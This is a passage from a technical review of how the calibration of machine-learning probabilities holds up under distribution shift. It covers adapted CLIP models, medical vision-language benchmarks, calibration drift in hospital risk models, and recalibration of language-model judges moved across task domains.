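| DLAE | 64.1 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| TPS | 63.2 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |

The last column shows the paper's own method. When adaptation makes a prediction more certain (lower in entropy) than CLIP's original one, the method raises that image's temperature just enough to restore the original entropy. It needs no labels, but it depends on CLIP's original uncertainty being about right. CLIP was underconfident on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. Adaptation with DPE reduced ECE there from 5.1% to 1.7%, but restoring the original uncertainty raised it to 5.4%.

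A temperature fitted on source data helped on average but made calibration much worse in one case. After adaptation with TDA, it reduced ECE on three of the variants, for example from 15.1% to 4.0% on the newer photographs, but raised it from 1.5% to 11.0% on the artistic renderings.

Prompt tuning, another way to adapt CLIP, learns a better text prompt from a few labelled images and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On the same four variants, *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.9% for zero-shot CLIP, 3.0% after ordinary prompt tuning and 2.0% with its calibration method. These gains are small in absolute terms. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that its calibration method was robust on these variants, but both papers tested their own methods.

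Medical images are a harder test. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) applied seven approaches, from zero-shot classification to temperature scaling and special training losses, to general and medical vision-language models. They ranked the approaches by ECE on source data and again on other collections of eye images, X-rays or tissue samples. Across 30 such comparisons, the rank correlation averaged −0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The approach best calibrated on the source was therefore no more likely than the others to be best calibrated elsewhere. No single correlation was significantly positive, but this is less informative than the average, because with only seven approaches two rankings must agree very closely to reach significance.

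For most approaches, ECE was higher on the new collections than on the source. Two approaches that use the model's zero-shot predictions as a reference sometimes had lower ECE on the new collections, but their source ECE varied widely between models and was often high, which left more room for improvement. Sharifdeen and colleagues found no approach that was reliable on both.

Medical pretraining generally lowered ECE, but it wasn't enough to ensure good calibration. On X-rays, BioMedCLIP was much better calibrated than MedCLIP, although both had learned from medical images and text. BioMedCLIP's training set was far larger and more varied, which may explain the difference. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the calibration of current general-purpose models that accept images.

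## Evidence from hospital risk models and language-model judges

A hospital risk model is a two-class classifier that gives each patient a probability of an event such as death or readmission. The hospital later learns which patients had the event, so its records show how well calibrated those probabilities remained through naturally occurring changes in patients, treatments and record-keeping.

### Drift over the years

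Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted whether a patient would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They then tested the models on the next nine years of admissions. The models separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well throughout, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but all seven overestimated the risk. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. The regression models' overestimates grew, while those of the random forest and the neural network stayed small.

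That ranking of model types doesn't hold in every study. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a study of readmissions in which logistic regression stayed calibrated on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees gave probabilities that were somewhat too extreme.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found that random forests also drifted in a longer study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained the forests on veterans' operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on 1.57 million operations. Calibration worsened for all three outcomes, most of all for readmission, whose rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Averaging the predictions of many decision trees, as a random forest does, did not prevent this.

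In a second version, software monitored calibration and refitted the probabilities to recent outcomes whenever calibration deteriorated. Over the ten years, the software recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, which kept calibration stable or restored it. But the software monitored calibration only across the whole population, which was 91% male. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men but not for women, and recalibration helped men more.

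A model can get better at ranking patients while its calibration deteriorates. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to predict admissions from emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017. On 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, the AUC averaged 0.875, up from 0.860, and the Brier score improved from 0.129 to 0.119. But ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.047. The hospital would add up the probabilities to forecast how many beds it needs, and the average daily error of that forecast rose from less than 0.1 beds to 7.4.

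Retraining every six months on all earlier visits kept ECE to 0.026, and retraining every three months was no better. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar difference, with an ECE of 0.052 for a model that was never updated and 0.031 with weekly retraining. All these remedies use labels from later visits.

### Whether unlabelled data would have revealed the error

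EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Judging by the model's inputs, patients had become sicker, so a hospital that had no outcome data and assumed covariate shift would have expected mortality to rise. A label-shift correction would probably also have predicted a rise, because high scores had become more common.

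In another case, the average prediction did not reveal the miscalibration. The Veterans Health Administration uses a logistic regression called CAN to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million patients. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined 27.8 million of its predictions in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. The average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, almost entirely during the pandemic. The AUC stayed stable, but the model became miscalibrated for the patients at highest risk. Of those it ranked in the top tenth, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days at the start of the period and 14.3% at the end.

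The error doesn't always go in the same direction. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a model of severe tooth loss that nobody updated after 2016. By 2024, there were 0.79 actual cases for each predicted one in the survey the model came from. In a different US health survey, there were 1.35. Lowering every probability would have improved calibration in the first survey and worsened it in the second.

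### Moving a model to other patients

Clinical studies often describe miscalibration with a slope and an intercept. Researchers fit a line that predicts the log odds of the event from the model's log odds. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the model's probabilities are too extreme. When the slope is close to 1, a negative intercept means the probabilities are too high.

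The table covers three models. The kidney model in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* was built on data from a US intensive-care database, and its developers tested it on 395 stays after heart surgery at a hospital in Wuxi, China. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested a lung-disease model on later patients and tested versions of it on patients from regions left out of the fitting. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients. For the lung-disease model, the intercept is the average error in log odds.

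| Model and new patients | Slope | Intercept | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, Wuxi | 1.06 | −2.11 | Much too high |
| Lung disease, later patients | 0.99 | +0.28 | Too low |
| Lung disease, London | 0.93 | +0.46 | Too low |
| Lung disease, North East | 1.01 | 0.00 | About right on average |
| Thirst after surgery, later patients | 0.58 | −1.23 | Too high and too extreme |

The kidney result is almost exactly what label shift would produce. The injury affected 76.2% of patients in the source data and 28.1% in Wuxi. The label-shift correction adds ln(0.281/0.719) − ln(0.762/0.238) = −2.10 to every patient's log odds and leaves the slope unchanged, so a predicted risk of 80% becomes 33%. Other things may also have changed, but a hospital that knew its own injury rate could have removed most of the error. The uncorrected model's Brier score was 0.364, worse than the 0.202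 it would have scored by giving every patient the average risk of 28.1%.

Label shift can't explain the thirst result. The share of patients with moderate to severe thirst fell only from 55.0% to 50.7%, which would account for an intercept of −0.17. None of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the two groups, so comparing unlabelled data would have given little warning. With so few patients, the cause could be a changed relation between inputs and thirst, or overfitting in the original model.

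The lung model's error in London means that about 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% had the event. A correction that suited London would probably have been wrong for the North East, although the estimate there is imprecise.

Training on data from many hospitals may help a model stay calibrated on new data. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after heart surgery with models trained on 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals. The injury rate was 24.8% in the training data, 28.8% in later operations and 18.6% at four other hospitals, yet the models were generally well calibrated on both test sets. Differences in the inputs apparently accounted for most of the difference in rates, as expected under covariate shift. The most important input was an early blood test for creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose the injury,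 so the test result's meaning probably varies little between hospitals. But Cao and colleagues didn't check calibration at individual hospitals, so overestimates at some could have cancelled out underestimates at others.

In the benchmarks, corrupted images usually lower accuracy and leave networks overconfident. In these hospital records, the AUC often held up while the average predicted risk was wrong. Temperature scaling is poorly suited to correcting that error, as it was to label shift. A random forest in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a new centre, but it was overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.30, and it overestimated the average risk, with 0.61 actual cases for each predicted one.

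### What hospital records say about causes

Records like these show that calibration changed, but they rarely show why. Kolla and colleagues found marked changes in 19 of CAN's inputs, including office visits, telehealth and laboratory tests. Retraining the model without the shifted or most influential inputs did not reduce the drift. The inputs probably changed together, and the study did not measure whether their relationship to the outcome also changed.

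A registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020 shows how hard it is to identify concept shift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 22 of 48 patient characteristics had associations with death that changed over time. After adjustment for the mix of hospitals and patients, only six did. Much of the apparent concept shift therefore reflected changes in which hospitals and patients were in the registry, and even the remaining six could reflect changes in something the registry didn't record.

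*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in use at one healthcare organisation. Calibration often deteriorated before discrimination did, and the deterioration was more strongly associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. A hospital can monitor missing data without waiting for outcomes. This may show when to investigate, but not what the correct probability is.

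Published calibration results may also be unrepresentative. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites a review that found machine-learning studies of kidney injury seldom reported calibration.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge rates the answers of another language model, and its score can decide whether software accepts an answer or sends it to a person. Afrin and Shihab, whose impossibility proofs appeared earlier, also tested whether a correction fitted to a judge on one kind of task works on another. They used eight domains, including mathematics, computer code, summaries and general knowledge, with 40 questions each. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be rated, and stated a number between 0 and 1 for how correct it was. One test worked as follows:

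1. Fit a calibrator to the judge's scores on 24 labelled answers from one domain.
2. Apply it unchanged to 24 answers from another domain.
3. Compare the Brier score there with that of the judge's original scores.

They did this for every pair of domains with 13 judges. They then repeated it for eight of those judges with answers from a second model, for 1,176 transfers in total. The table shows the 448 transfers in the main experiment, with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

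| Calibration | Change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature fitted on source | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling fitted on source | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | +0.023 | 0.439 | 49% |
| One temperature for the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
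| Temperature fitted on 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |

The original scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. Always predicting 0.5 would give 0.25, and the best method in the table reached 0.243. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing unjustified confidence, and the resulting probabilities were still of little use for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

This also helps explain why temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling. A high temperature pulls every probability towards 0.5, while Platt scaling also learns how often answers were right in the source domain. If a judge's scores carry no information and 20% of source answers are right, Platt scaling gives every answer a probability of 0.2. In a domain where 70% are right, those predictions have a Brier score of 0.46.

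Better judges benefited less from recalibration. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on source data made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284. This agrees with Hekler and colleagues' finding that recalibration can harm recent image networks under shift, though Afrin and Shihab tested only one judge of this strength.

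### Testing covariate shift and label shift separately

A correction can fail on real data because the assumption about the shift is wrong or because the method is faulty. Afrin and Shihab therefore built artificial shifts from the judges' records, where they knew which assumption held.

In the covariate-shift tests, high scores were common in the source and low scores were common in the target, but answers with a given score were right equally often in both. In the hardest version, answers with low scores were right more often than those with high scores, a pattern that the form of Platt scaling used can't represent. Importance weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as with the true weights. Under a milder shift, it made no difference. In the label-shift test, the share of correct answers fell by 25 percentage points. EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214,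 and using the true class proportions lowered it to 0.173. No method helped under pure concept shift, where the relation between scores and correctness was reversed.

Both corrections worked when their assumptions held, but neither helped between real domains. A classifier using word counts from the questions typically separated source from target perfectly, so judged by word counts, the source contained nothing resembling the target. Another representation might have shown some overlap. After clipping, the 24 source examples had nearly equal weights, with a typical effective sample size of 23.9, so weighting changed almost nothing. At the Australian emergency department, a similar classifier separated old visits from new ones with an AUC of only 0.70. Weighting would have had more overlap to use there, but Williams and colleagues didn't try it.

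### Accuracy gaps as a warning sign

The difference between source and target in the share of correct answers, which Afrin and Shihab call the accuracy gap, was a weak guide to whether a developer should trust a calibrator. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 for answers from the second model. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the result would have inflated the first figure to 0.44. The Brier score of the judge's original scores on 16 target answers predicted the error after calibration more dependably.

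The drop in accuracy from source to target, minus the drop in average score, gives a lower limit on the calibration error in the target. Suppose 80% of source answers are right and the calibrated scores there also average 80%. In the target, 60% of answers are right and the scores average 75%. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points but the average score by only 5, so the calibration error must be at least 15 points. If the average target score were also 60%, the limit would be zero, but the calibrator could still be badly wrong.

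Afrin and Shihab turned this limit into a test that rejects a calibrator only when its error must exceed 10 points, after allowing for sampling error. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each domain, the test rejected 13% of the calibrators whose error exceeded 10 points. With the 16 labels available in the real experiment, it rejected none. Measuring the gap requires target labels anyway, and fitting a temperature to those 16 labels was far more useful.

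The audit scored each transfer on only 24 answers, so only the averages are very informative. Another limit is that a small language model assigned many of the labels for summaries. The judges also stated their confidence in words, which may be less reliable than the probabilities they compute internally.

### Calibrating language models without labels

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses those internal probabilities to adjust a model's stated confidence. The method asks a model whether its own answer is correct, takes the probability of the reply "True", and trains the model to state a confidence closer to that probability. Training starts only when the incoming questions change, and it used 6% to 26% of them. For four small models on four domains, ECE fell by 56% to 78%. Unlike Tent, the method doesn't directly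 reward certainty, but it still depends on the probability of "True" being better calibrated than the stated confidence in the new domain. Because the method trains on the new questions, these results don't show how well it would work on a shift it hadn't trained on.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's answers in place of labels, and tests the calibrator on data unlike those used to fit it. With mathematics problems in eight languages, the researchers fitted it on one group of languages and tested it on the others, for example on Romance and non-Romance languages. ECE averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's token probabilities, and the Brier score was 0.14 instead of 0.17. A version that also used token probabilities was well calibrated on data like those used to fit it, but did worse than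 the uncorrected probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems, apparently because the relation between token probability and agreement differed between the sets.
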